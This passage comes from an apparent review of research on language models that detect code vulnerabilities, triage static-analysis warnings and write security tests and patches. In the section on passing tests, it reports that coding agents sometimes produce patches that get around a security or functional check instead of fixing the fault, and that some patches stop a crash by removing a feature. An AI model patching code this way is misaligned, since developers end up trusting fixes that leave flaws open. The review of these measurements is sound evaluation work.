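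The case for testing is stronger here than on the balanced test set. Testing removes about 81 false alarms and adds 1.4 misses, or 57 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. The ratio was 3 to 1 on the balanced set, and it is higher here only because safe code is 19 times as common as vulnerable code. At 10 minutes per warning, testing saves between nine and ten hours of review for each additional vulnerability missed. Some teams would accept that tradeoff, especially if they could use the time for better checks.

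Fewer false alarms may also make people more willing to read the remaining warnings. According to *RealVuln*, developers stop trusting a tool at a false positive rate of roughly 30 percent. Claude flagged 44 percent of the safe snippets when given only a constitution and 36 percent after testing, so even the full system would exceed that threshold.

The example assumes that Claude's error rates stay the same on ordinary code, which is doubtful. The safe snippets in the test are repaired versions of vulnerable programs and deal with security-sensitive tasks, so Claude probably flags them by mistake more often than it would most safe code. But vulnerabilities spread across several files may be harder to find than those in a short snippet.

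### What the counts leave open

The test covers 14 types of weakness in short, self-contained snippets, and the team leaves whole files and repositories for future work. In the main experiment, the store of examples did not include the types under test, and the average gain in F1 over direct prompting was 0.04. In a separate experiment that included them, the average gain was 0.05, so better-matched examples appear to help only a little.

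Microsoft Research and its partners match keywords in the model's answer to determine whether it judged the code safe or unsafe, so a model that flags a vulnerable snippet for the wrong reason could receive credit for finding the flaw.

Both models are now old, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. The ICML version uses the newer GPT-5 only to summarize examples into a constitution. The nearest evidence on current models comes from a different kind of review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models could read the whole codebase and received credit only if they explained the root cause. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the eight, also judged the explanations.

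The best model, Grok 4.6, missed 22 percent of the vulnerabilities, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, missed 68 percent. In most of these misses, the model still reported some other problem. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, missed 69 vulnerabilities but returned an empty report for only 6 of them. In 68 percent of all misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Counting only safe and unsafe verdicts would have recorded those cases as successes.

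Yang and colleagues also found that running a model inside a security system can increase or reduce misses. When GPT-5.6 sol ran inside OpenAI's Codex Security, which scans code changes without running them, it found 126 vulnerabilities instead of 148. The number of reports with no findings rose from 41 to 72, so 27 percent of the vulnerable changes received the equivalent of a clean verdict. Anthropic's Defending Code system raised the share of vulnerabilities that Opus 5.5 found by 7.7 percentage points on the tasks it completed, but the median cost was about ten times as high and there were more findings to read. The systems differed in their prompts and budgets, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one component.

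## Flaws that the first reading and the written principles miss

Most of the vulnerabilities that BlueCodeAgent missed seem to have gone unnoticed in its first reading, before any test existed. A model can miss a flaw at this stage even if it reads every line correctly. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked the model deepseek-chat to predict the output of short Python programs and then checked the factual claims in its reasoning. All 337 claims that they could check against the program's structure were correct. When the same model looked for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, its statements about individual lines were again almost always right, and its errors were omissions and poor judgments.

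### Looking for the wrong weakness

A comment in BlueCodeAgent's Algorithm 1 describes the first reading as the analysis of a specific vulnerability type. If the model checks for the wrong type, it can miss the flaw even if it does that analysis well. Someone checking the employee function for injection may see the placeholder in the query and stop there, without asking who is allowed to read the record.

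In large projects, the model must also work out which functions matter. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, describe a memory leak (CWE-401) in a C file of more than 17,000 lines. The code allocates a message with `nlmsg_new`, then returns early without freeing it. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, searched the file for functions that allocate memory. Neither recognized `nlmsg_new` as one, and both missed the leak.

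This kind of miss was typical. Codex missed 44 of 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities, and Claude Code missed 45. Li and colleagues traced 40 of each agent's misses to the agent either not recognizing a relevant function or never examining the place where the code called it. The missed flaws also tended to be in longer files, which BlueCodeAgent's test does not include.

### A check that does not protect

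A model may also find the right operation, see a check next to it and assume that the check works. Here is a small C function, adapted from an example by Li and Pei (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*:

```c
int limit_index(int strict, int n) {
    if (strict && n > MAX)
        n = MAX;
    return n;
}
```

The function appears to keep `n` within bounds, but does so only when `strict` is on. With `strict` off, an attacker's value passes through unchanged. Li and Pei observed that models often call such code safe without working out whether the check applies. They attribute this to a statistical shortcut that many conventional tools also rely on: code that contains a check is usually safe.

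A function in the Linux kernel's sound system has a gap like this that is easy to miss. The function finds a sound control, such as a volume setting, from an ID that the user supplies. The ID's fields include `numid` and `index`. If `numid` is zero, the function searches a list and accepts only an `index` within the range of a known control. Otherwise, it looks up the control by `numid` and returns immediately, without checking `index`. An attacker can therefore supply a valid nonzero `numid` with any `index`. A model that sees the range checks but overlooks the early return will wrongly conclude that later code can rely on `index` being in range.

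Models also confuse rejecting a bad value with correcting a value computed from it. Suppose a program computes `u = v + 1` and then forces `u` into the range 0 to 100. This makes `u` safe to use but does not limit `v`. If the program had instead stopped with an error when `u` was out of range, `v` would have been limited too.

The same mistake can happen with cleanup code. In a case from the image-processing program ImageMagick, Claude Code saw that a line near the end of a function released a block of memory, and it judged the function safe. But an earlier `return` skipped that line, so the memory leaked.

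People make these errors too. Human reviewers of an earlier set of kernel warnings dismissed four that were real bugs. In one, a check seemed to make the value safe, but an attacker could bypass it.

### Asking a model whether a warning is real

Li and Pei built BugLens to avoid such mistakes. It takes warnings from Suture, a conventional tool that tracks untrusted input through the Linux kernel, and uses a language model to decide which are real. About 90 percent of Suture's warnings are false.

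The first prompt tells the model to assume that an attacker can set the flagged value to anything and bypass every check. If even that could not cause a memory error or make the system hang, BugLens dismisses the warning. Otherwise, the model goes through four steps:

1. Find the conditions under which the program reaches the dangerous operation.
2. Collect the checks and corrections that might limit the value along the way.
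3. For each path through those checks, work out when the program takes it and which values it lets through.
4. Decide whether the checks prevent the bug on every path that reaches the operation.

BugLens gives the model written guidance, with worked examples, on spotting bypasses and telling a rejected value from a corrected copy. The model can request the source code of other functions. BugLens queries the model several times and takes the most common answer.

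For comparison, Li and Pei also simply asked each model whether the reported case was vulnerable. They used 120 warnings about the kernel's sound code, 22 of them real bugs and 98 false alarms. The table shows how many real bugs each model missed and how many false alarms it accepted as real.

| Model | Simple question: missed / false alarms | Steps without guidance: missed / false alarms | Full BugLens: missed / false alarms |
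|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 / 7 | 10 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| o1 | 18 / 6 | 8 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 / 23 | 7 / 7 | 1 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 / 24 | 14 / 4 | 12 / 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 / 51 | 17 / 2 | 13 / 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 / 42 | 10 / 6 | 4 / 7 |

Li and Pei conclude that the simple question produces many false negatives. That is clearly true of OpenAI's o3-mini and o1, which each dismissed 18 of the 22 real bugs. The other four models each missed one to six, and their main problem was accepting false alarms.

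Splitting the task into steps without the guidance increased misses for four of the six models. Li and Pei suspect that the steps made the models overconfident: after collecting signs that a value was valid, they tended to dismiss the warning without analyzing whether an attacker could get around the checks. Adding the guidance reduced misses for every model, to zero for o3-mini. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which BlueCodeAgent also uses, still missed 13 bugs with the full system, compared with one when it answered the simple question. Its F1 nevertheless rose from 0.44 to 0.54 because it accepted only two false alarms instead of 51.

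A separate comparison supports the idea that visible checks mislead models. Li and Pei ran the first stage with and without the instruction to assume that attackers can bypass every check. With the instruction, the six models together dismissed five real bugs out of a possible 132, down from 28 without it. But they also let through about twice as many false alarms for the later steps to sort out, 288 instead of 141.

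The team wrote the guidance after studying BugLens's misses, so the perfect score with o3-mini may not carry over to other code. *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, the conference version of the paper by Li, Zhang and colleagues, dates the experiments to April 2025, and all six models are now old. BugLens also starts from a warning that points to a particular line, whereas BlueCodeAgent has to find the suspicious line itself in its first reading.

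### Stopping at the end of a list

A checklist can help a model look in the right places, but it can also lead the model to stop looking. Liu and Gao saw this in a pilot with deepseek-chat on 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched C and C++ functions. They wrote a program that lists the sensitive operations in a function, such as array accesses and divisions. For each operation, it lists the conditions that always hold at that point and those the function fails to guarantee, such as an upper limit on an array index.

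A pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the patched one. The model got 10 pairs right when it reasoned step by step without the list of facts, and 11 when it received the list as background. When Liu and Gao presented the same facts as a checklist of obligations to settle, it got only 5 or 6 right, because it called more functions safe after working through the items. Tossing a coin for each function would get 7 or 8 right on average.

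They also asked the model to reconsider its verdict in light of the listed concerns, and it then got 9 pairs right. It changed seven verdicts, and in five of those it flagged a patched function that it had correctly cleared before.

Ruling out every item on a list shows only that the function has none of the listed problems. This list came from a program that looks at one function at a time, so it could not include flaws that depend on how other code calls the function. With 30 pairs and one model, a drop of four or five pairs could be partly due to chance. The pilot led Liu and Gao to run a much larger experiment on how models treat false statements in such notes.

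### What a constitution adds

The constitution in BlueCodeAgent had the opposite effect from the checklist and made both models flag more code. Compared with direct prompting, GPT-4o issued a net 12 more warnings, 8 of them correct, and Claude issued a net 15 more, 7 of them correct. If the extra warnings had fallen at random on snippets that each model had previously cleared, about five of GPT-4o's and three of Claude's would have been correct. The principles therefore seem to have helped the models choose which code to flag, as well as making them flag more of it.

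The format of the text may explain the difference. A BlueCodeAgent constitution describes both safe and unsafe code and doesn't ask the model to tick off items. But the two experiments also used different models and programming languages, and nobody has compared the two formats directly.

BlueCodeAgent's stored examples don't cover every kind of flaw. Six of their 13 CWE types are forms of injection, and others concern weak cryptography and unsafe file paths. The 14 types in the test include missing and incorrect authorization, requests forged from another website, unverified signatures and a lack of limits on resource use. Many of these flaws come from a step the programmer left out.

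The examples most similar to the code under review also may not share its flaw. For the employee function, they might well be about injection, since the function builds a database query. The resulting principles would then direct the judge's attention to the query, the one part of the code that is already safe.

In the ICML version of their paper, Microsoft Research and its partners report an average F1 gain over direct prompting of 0.09 (not 0.05, as stated earlier) when the store contained the tested CWE types and 0.04 when it did not. Matching examples thus appear to more than double the benefit, but the two experiments used different test sets. The F1 gains also do not measure how many additional vulnerabilities the models found.

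When the tested types are unfamiliar, the choice of examples may matter little. Replacing the store of code with SecEval, a collection of 2,182 general cybersecurity questions and answers, left GPT-4o's F1 with a constitution and no tests at 0.66. On CWEval, where the original store covered 55 percent of the CWE types, a constitution raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.66 to 0.72, which only matches the score for flagging everything.

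Vul-RAG, another system in the comparison, gives the model knowledge drawn from past vulnerabilities, but this barely changed the scores. GPT-4o scored 0.63 with Vul-RAG and 0.64 without it, while Claude scored 0.76 with it and 0.75 without.

Written guidance helped much more when it contained facts about the project. Li and colleagues took 50 known memory leaks and gave each tool a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory in that project. With the list, Codex found 45 of the leaks instead of 34, Claude Code found 48 instead of 40, and CodeQL found 28 instead of 3. A general principle such as "release any memory you allocate" does not identify `nlmsg_new` as a function that allocates memory.

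The lists in this experiment were complete and correct, but a development team would have to write and maintain its own. Li and colleagues report only how many leaks each tool found with the lists, so it is unclear whether false alarms increased. Even with these lists, CodeQL missed 22 of the 50 leaks, often because its rules do not follow memory that the program has stored in a larger data structure.

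### When a conventional tool reports nothing

A judge may also see that a conventional tool found no problems and take this as a sign that the code is safe. On BlueCodeAgent's test snippets, such a result would have been nearly worthless. Each tool's F1 limits how many vulnerabilities it can have found:

| Tool | F1 | Vulnerable snippets found, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.01 | 1 or 2 |
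| Semgrep | 0.13 | 10 to 20 |
| Bandit | 0.22 | 17 to 35 |

The lower number assumes that the tool raised no false alarms, and the higher number assumes that it flagged every repaired snippet. Even Bandit, the best of the three, missed at least 75 percent of the vulnerabilities. At least 47 percent of the snippets that Bandit did not flag were vulnerable, compared with half of the whole test set, so the lack of a warning was little evidence that a snippet was safe.

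A clean scan would be stronger evidence against weaknesses that the tool has good rules for. Semgrep and Bandit caught most of the insecure programs on the RiskyPy tasks, which Lunghi and colleagues selected to trigger the tools. A judge that sees only "no issues found" cannot tell whether the tool checked for the relevant flaw or has no rule for it.

Conventional tools did little better on whole projects, even though Li and colleagues selected rules that matched the weaknesses being tested. CodeQL found 15 of the 110 vulnerabilities in C and C++, while Semgrep and the Clang Static Analyzer found none. In Java, CodeQL found 14 percent of the vulnerabilities, Semgrep 7 percent and SpotBugs 15 percent, compared with 64 percent for Codex and 82 percent for Claude Code.

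Microsoft Research and its partners also tested a hybrid that gave GPT-4o the output of conventional tools. Its F1 was 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 that GPT-4o scored alone. GPT-4o may have dropped correct warnings when the tools reported nothing, or the tools' false alarms may have misled it. The F1 score is not enough to tell which happened, because the hybrid could have scored 0.61 by finding anywhere from 61 to 124 of the 140 vulnerable snippets, compared with the 121 that GPT-4o found alone.

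## Tests that pass on vulnerable code

Passing tests can lead BlueCodeAgent's final judge to withdraw a correct warning. A test that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but a passing test shows only that its inputs did not trigger the flaw in that environment.

A flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library used throughout the Maven build system, illustrates the difference. As Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, explain, the library unpacked archives without checking where each file would end up. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library then wrote outside the target folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path begins with the path of the target folder:

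```text
/tmp/x/target            the target folder
/tmp/x/escape.txt        rejected: does not begin with /tmp/x/target
/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f     accepted, although it is in another folder
```

After this fix, tests pass for the reported file name and for any longer chain of `../` that leads above the target folder. But the check only compares characters, so it also accepts a neighboring folder whose name begins with the target folder's name. The project closed this gap in 2025, more than nine years later.

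How far a pass should reduce suspicion depends on how often the test would have caught a real flaw. Let *p* be the share of tested programs that are vulnerable and *s* the share of those in which the test triggers the flaw. If safe programs always pass, the probability that a program is vulnerable after passing is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

With a constitution, Claude flagged 123 vulnerable snippets and 62 safe ones, so the probability *p* that a flagged snippet was vulnerable was about 66 percent. If the snippet then passed a test that triggers 30 percent of flaws, that probability would fall only to 58 percent. Passing a test that triggers 90 percent would lower it to 17 percent. Nobody has measured *s*, the share of flaws a test triggers, for tests that a model has just written.

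A failing test is strong evidence of a vulnerability only if it checks for a real security violation. If the see_user_profile function had wrongly refused to show an administrator a profile, the test program would have printed a message beginning "Vulnerability exists", even though refusing leaks nothing.

### How a model-written test can mislead

BlueCodeAgent's tests tend to check only for the flaw named in the first reading. Algorithm 1 does not list the constitution among the test writer's inputs, so if the first reading omits one of the constitution's principles, the test writer may never receive it.

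Even a warning about the right flaw may describe a symptom rather than the cause. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler sometimes fails to pack a function's arguments into a list, and the program crashes later when another component tries to read that list. A coding agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, so a test that repeated it would pass, but the compiler's mistake remained, and a similar operation on a different type of data still read memory out of bounds.

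A test's expected result can also contain the same mistake as the code. In the invented version of see_user_profile that lets guests read every profile, a model might infer from the access condition that guests are supposed to have this access. It would then write a test that expects a guest's request to succeed, and the flawed code would pass.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often LLM-generated tests pass on code with ordinary bugs. They inserted small faults into 145 past code changes from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. They gave a language model the code from before each change and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version, and had it write tests. Depending on the project,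 8 to 17 percent of the tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, and only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and correct versions.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for a security judge. The model in this study revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or ran out of attempts, as many test generators do, whereas BlueCodeAgent generates tests to find flaws. Telling the model what the code is supposed to do can help, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that even then, people had to check the expected results.

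Some tests leave out the setting in which the flaw matters. BlueCodeAgent runs a snippet alone in a container, with no other users or live website unless the test program simulates them. Its test set includes cross-site request forgery (CWE-352), in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. A test that calls the function directly as a legitimate user will pass whether or not the code can recognize a forged request.

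Other tests run the vulnerable code but don't check its results closely enough. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation in which five language models wrote unit tests for 25 open-source projects. Many of the tests executed code containing a deliberately inserted fault, but their checks were too loose to detect it.

A test may also pass without running as intended. In the see_user_profile program, one test adds a user with no role and expects the answer "Profile not found". If the setup had failed to add the user, the function would have given the same answer and the test would still have passed.

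For this reason, Iranmanesh and colleagues classify each attempted exploit as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout, a failed build or a missing test program never counts as evidence that the code blocked the attack. The benchmark AutoPatchBench is less strict. One of its checks compares a patched program with a correctly repaired one, and if the comparison times out on both, the benchmark counts them as behaving the same (Meta, 2025).

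Finally, the test program may print a conclusion that goes beyond what it checked, as in the see_user_profile case. Claude wrote in its test plan that "All tests should pass if the authorization system is working correctly." That is reasonable, but the final judge relied on the reverse claim, that the system must be working correctly because all the tests passed.

### Flaws that short tests rarely trigger

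Some weaknesses don't change the output of a short, ordinary test. Four of the 14 types in BlueCodeAgent's test set are like this. Weak cryptography is too, but it appeared only in the store of examples.

| Weakness | In the test set? | Why a short test may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Race between a check and an action (CWE-367) | Yes | Nothing changes between the two steps |
| Uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) | Yes | The test makes too few or too small requests |
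| Allocation without limits (CWE-770) | Yes | The test never asks for an excessive amount |
| Inefficient text pattern (CWE-1333) | Yes | Short inputs finish quickly |
| Weak cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327) | No | Encryption and decryption still work |
| Predictable random numbers (CWE-338) | No | The numbers look random in a small sample |

In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which events happen. For example, a program might check that a user has permission to read a file and then open it. If an attacker replaces the file between these two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. A test in which nothing changes the file always produces the safe result. To expose the flaw, a test must replace the file between the two steps, and repeating an ordinary test may never do that.

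Programs use text patterns to check input such as email addresses, and a test can miss a slow pattern if its input is too short. The pattern `^(a+)+$` matches text made up entirely of the letter "a", but it allows the letters to be divided into groups in many ways. When a different character at the end prevents a match, a simple matching program tries every division before giving up. For *n* letters there are 2^(*n* − 1) divisions, which is 512 for 10 letters but about 537 million for 30. A test with a 10-letter input would finish almost instantly, while an input 20 letters longer could tie up a server.

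Tests for ordinary programming tasks have a similar weakness. In *Themis*, a study of how tests are used to reward models during training, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe "slow positives", correct but inefficient programs that pass because the tests don't include demanding inputs. They added systematic tests for extreme cases because a few typical examples were not enough to distinguish fast solutions from slow ones.

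Tests may not expose weak cryptography, even with a large input. A test that checks whether a program can encrypt a message and recover it will also pass if the program uses an algorithm that attackers know how to break. Looking for the algorithm's name in the code is often a better check, and SecCodeBench-V2 uses LLM judges for such cases.

BlueCodeAgent's published counts are totals for all 14 weakness types, so they don't show whether testing removed more correct warnings about races or resource limits than about other flaws. Repair benchmarks also provide little evidence about races. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes only one race condition among its 209 vulnerabilities, perhaps partly because its benchmark accepts only flaws that can be reproduced on demand.

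### How often model-written tests expose known flaws

Writing a test that triggers a flaw is difficult even when the writer knows the flaw exists. Vul4J is a collection of Java vulnerabilities with tests that expose them. Its creators examined 899 vulnerabilities but included only 79 because they could not reproduce the rest, according to *A Match Made in Heaven?* (2025).

Antal, Bán and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging GPT-4 for Vulnerability-Witnessing Unit Test Generation*, asked GPT-4 to write tests for some of these vulnerabilities, using the code from before and after each fix. The tests were syntactically correct 66.5 percent of the time, but automatic checks could confirm that they worked as intended in only 7.5 percent of cases. Antal and colleagues thought most of the tests were useful drafts that a person could finish with little effort. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer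 models should do better. But GPT-4 could compare the flawed code with the fix, which BlueCodeAgent's test writer cannot do.

More recent evidence is much more favorable. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a language model with relevant context detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs (69 percent), while existing human-written tests detected 5 (17.2 percent). The comparison favors the model because the human tests were general-purpose, while the study concerned tests written when someone fixes a bug. It also covers bugs in general, not just security flaws. Still, it shows that model-written tests can be effective when the model has good information about what to test.

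### Patches that stop one crash but not the next

Research on automated repair has measured on a larger scale how much a single security test can miss. Researchers give a coding agent a vulnerable program and an input that crashes it, and the agent writes a patch. They then check whether the patched program still crashes on that input. The program can pass this test and still be vulnerable if another input triggers the same flaw.

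Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 such tasks in C and C++. They searched for more crashing inputs by fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically varied inputs. The more targeted of their two methods found a median of 33 additional crashing inputs per vulnerability. They also compared each patched program's normal behavior with that of a correctly repaired version. The table shows the results for the three best agents.

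| Agent | Original crash stopped | All collected crashes stopped | Normal behavior also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

Of the patches that stopped the original crash, 16 to 23 percent failed on at least one other crashing input. The further drop in the last column comes mostly from patches that changed the program's behavior on harmless inputs, which is a serious defect but not necessarily a vulnerability. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions active when the program crashed, so the share of incomplete patches may be lower for simpler flaws.

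Iranmanesh and colleagues used an attacking agent instead of fuzzing. The agent wrote an exploit for a known vulnerability, and a second agent patched the program until the exploit stopped working. The attacker then studied the patched program and looked for another way to exploit the same weakness. It found one in 41 percent of runs across 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, and the system confirmed each new exploit by running it. When the attacker finds nothing, Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude only that this search failed.

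This result is also evidence for model-written tests, since the agent found flaws that the first exploit had missed. But the agent kept attacking after its first attempt stopped working, whereas BlueCodeAgent writes one test program and then gives its verdict.

Meta reported an even larger gap in 2025, using models that are now old. On 113 of the simpler vulnerabilities in AutoPatchBench, each model stopped the original crash in about 60 percent of cases. Its patches also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the correct repair in only 5 to 11 percent of all cases. Security experts examined 44 patches that had passed the fuzzing and accepted only five. All five passed the automated comparison, but so did seven patches that the experts rejected.

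Not all of these rejected patches left a security hole, because Meta also required patches to preserve the program's intended behavior. Yu and colleagues collected 2,952 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's existing tests. When they ran the tests that developers had written for the official fix, 1,250 of the patches, or 42 percent, failed.

In more than half of those failures, the patch violated the program's specification. In one example, the programming language PHP crashed when asked for a range of numbers from 9.9 to the text "0". The correct result is a list of ten numbers, but an automated patch stopped the crash by making PHP reject the request with an error, which removed a feature that programmers rely on. In another 515 cases, or 41 percent of the failures, the patch changed a different function from the official fix. Yu and colleagues take this as a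 sign that the repair missed the root cause, which could leave related flaws open. The 42 percent therefore measures incorrect repairs, not how many programs were still vulnerable.

More fuzzing would catch some incomplete repairs, but not all. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass a rerun of the input that caused the original crash, the developers' tests and fuzzing while the flaw remains reachable by another route.

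### Old flaws in heavily tested software

Large test suites have the same limitation. Yu and colleagues took their vulnerabilities from well-known open-source projects, many of which had thousands of tests. The compiler project LLVM had about 128,700 tests and contributed 26 vulnerabilities, while the main Python interpreter had 48,600 tests and contributed 33. Most such tests check that the software does what its users want, but triggering a flaw may require an input that no ordinary user would supply.

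Projects can also contain undiscovered flaws after dedicated security testing. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that language models are increasingly able to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that has already been extensively fuzzed or examined by expert security testers. The earlier testing wasn't necessarily poor, since it may have found many other flaws.

Official fixes can also leave gaps for years, even though the developers know about the flaw they are repairing. Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote exploits that still worked after projects released their original fixes. For 14 of the gaps these exposed, the projects later released another fix, up to nine and a half years after the first.

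### When a passing test is better evidence

Running code removes false alarms. BlueCodeAgent's final judge seems to do more than withdraw warnings at random, since with both models, testing removed a larger share of false alarms than of correct warnings. The counts do not show whether the tests triggered the flaws behind the remaining warnings, or whether the judge kept some of those warnings even though the tests had passed.

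Tests that experts write for a known flaw are much stronger evidence than tests a model writes during a review. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that, for Vul4J, researchers wrote missing tests by hand, following the steps in public vulnerability reports. Each Vul4J test fails on the vulnerable code and passes on the repaired version. This shows that the test can detect the flaw, so a pass on a new patch is good evidence that the patch blocks that attack. When BlueCodeAgent writes a test for unfamiliar code, it has no repaired version for comparison and no proof that the test would fail if the suspected flaw were real.

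Developers' tests for known flaws also prove fairly reliable when checked by manual review. Yu and colleagues examined 1,702 automated patches that had passed such tests and judged 74 percent equivalent to the official fix. Most of the others worked but were slower or harder to maintain. In 10 percent of cases, however, the patch got around a security or functional check instead of repairing the fault.

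*Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an application is exposed to a known flaw in a library it uses. The system gives the coding agent Codex details of the flaw and an existing test that exploits it, which Codex can adapt to the application. Earlier research found that such examples can greatly improve model-written vulnerability tests. Someone must already have found the flaw and written a test for it, whereas BlueCodeAgent's test writer has only a warning that may be wrong.

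## When the judge dismisses a warning that was right

Adding tests made BlueCodeAgent drop a few correct warnings, but too few to show which kinds a judge tends to drop. Researchers have collected many more cases in a related task, where a language model decides whether warnings from conventional static analysis tools are real. Those judges had no constitution and no output from security tests, so their error rates don't carry over to BlueCodeAgent. But like BlueCodeAgent, they had to decide whether to keep or drop each warning.

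An evaluation can measure wrong dismissals only if it includes enough true warnings, and some have had almost none. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in *Beyond Benchmarks*. A system called LLM4SA kept every true warning in a test on embedded operating systems, but only 13 of the 749 warnings were true. Its successor, LLM4FPM, correctly dismissed 37 of 43 false alarms from open-source C and C++ projects, but that sample contained no confirmed true warnings.

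### What the best filter cost

Xiong and Zhang measured both kinds of error. They ran four conventional tools on the OWASP Benchmark's 2,740 Java programs. Of these, 1,415 were vulnerable and 1,325 were safe. At least one tool flagged 1,303 of the safe programs, a false alarm rate of 98.3 percent. A language model then received the code and the tools' warnings and decided whether the reported vulnerability was real.

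The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat. Each model judged the warnings from a single prompt and also inside three agent frameworks, which are programs that give a model access to files and tools. Aider, a pair-programming assistant, took one round per warning. OpenHands, which gives the model a workspace like a developer's, and SWE-agent, which is designed to repair whole code repositories, usually took several.

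Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent removed the most false alarms, cutting the false alarm rate to 6.3 percent and leaving about 83 of the original 1,303. Its rate with a single prompt was 23.0 percent. GPT-5 also did best in SWE-agent, at 14.1 percent, while DeepSeek did best without a framework, at 11.2 percent.

Xiong and Zhang then ran the winning combination on the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of the 1,415 runs and wrongly dismissed the warning in 314 of them, or 22 percent. It lost one true warning for roughly every four false alarms it removed. They don't report wrong dismissals for the other 11 combinations on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether less thorough filters lost fewer true warnings.

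Because the benchmark is public, the models might have memorized which programs are vulnerable. Xiong and Zhang checked this by giving the models only a program's identifier, and all three scored at chance level.

### Which true warnings the judges dismissed

Four of the benchmark's 11 weakness types account for 289 of the 314 wrong dismissals:

- **Weak hashing:** the program uses an outdated algorithm to compute a digital fingerprint of some data.
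- **Weak cryptography:** the program uses a breakable encryption method.
- **Trust boundary violation:** the program stores a user's input alongside data it trusts, so later code may assume that someone has checked it.
- **Insecure cookie:** the program omits a setting that stops browsers from sending the cookie over an unencrypted connection.

Claude dismissed 77 percent of the true warnings about these weaknesses and 2.4 percent of the rest.

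*QASecClaw* is a useful comparison because it used the same programs. Semgrep was its only conventional tool, and the model Qwen 3.5 Plus judged the warnings. The system cut false alarms from 560 to 64 but also dismissed 40 of 1,273 true warnings (3.1 percent), which lowered recall from 0.900 to 0.871. The table compares how many true warnings each system dismissed, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

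| Weakness type | Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | *QASecClaw* |
|---|---|---|
| Weak hashing | 109 of 129 (84.5%) | 3 of 89 (3.4%) |
| Weak cryptography | 98 of 127 (77.2%) | 1 of 130 (0.8%) |
| Trust boundary violation | 64 of 83 (77.1%) | 33 of 68 (48.5%) |
| Insecure cookie | 18 of 36 (50.0%) | 0 of 36 |
| Command injection | 3 of 126 (2.4%) | 2 of 117 (1.7%) |
| SQL injection | 3 of 272 (1.1%) | 0 of 253 |
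| Cross-site scripting | 1 of 246 (0.4%) | 0 of 202 |
| Injection into directory (LDAP) or XML (XPath) queries | 0 of 42 | 0 of 40 |
| Path traversal and weak randomness | 18 of 350 (5.1%) | 1 of 338 (0.3%) |
| **All types** | **314 of 1,411 (22.3%)** | **40 of 1,273 (3.1%)** |

Both judges handled injection warnings well. Such a warning describes a route from a user's input to a sensitive operation that the judge can follow through the code. A warning about an outdated algorithm or a missing cookie setting involves no such route. The judge needs background knowledge that the algorithm is weak or that the setting matters, and it must count that as a flaw even if it finds no way to attack this particular program.

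Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may have treated these warnings as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. They did not measure whether this was the cause, and their detailed reading of the agents' reasoning covered safe programs, not the 314 wrong dismissals. Liu and Gao point out a similar gap in other research that combines language models with static analysis, where evaluations measure the end result but don't isolate how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence.

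One case that Xiong and Zhang examined shows how a judge could confuse "not exploitable here" with "not a flaw". A program appeared to use an insecure encryption mode because its code named one as the fallback. The agent opened a configuration file, found that the program used a different mode, and correctly dismissed the warning. But it also argued that an attacker could not control the text being encrypted, which is irrelevant because weak encryption can expose a secret no matter who wrote it. If the program had used the insecure mode, the same argument could have led the agent to dismiss a true warning.

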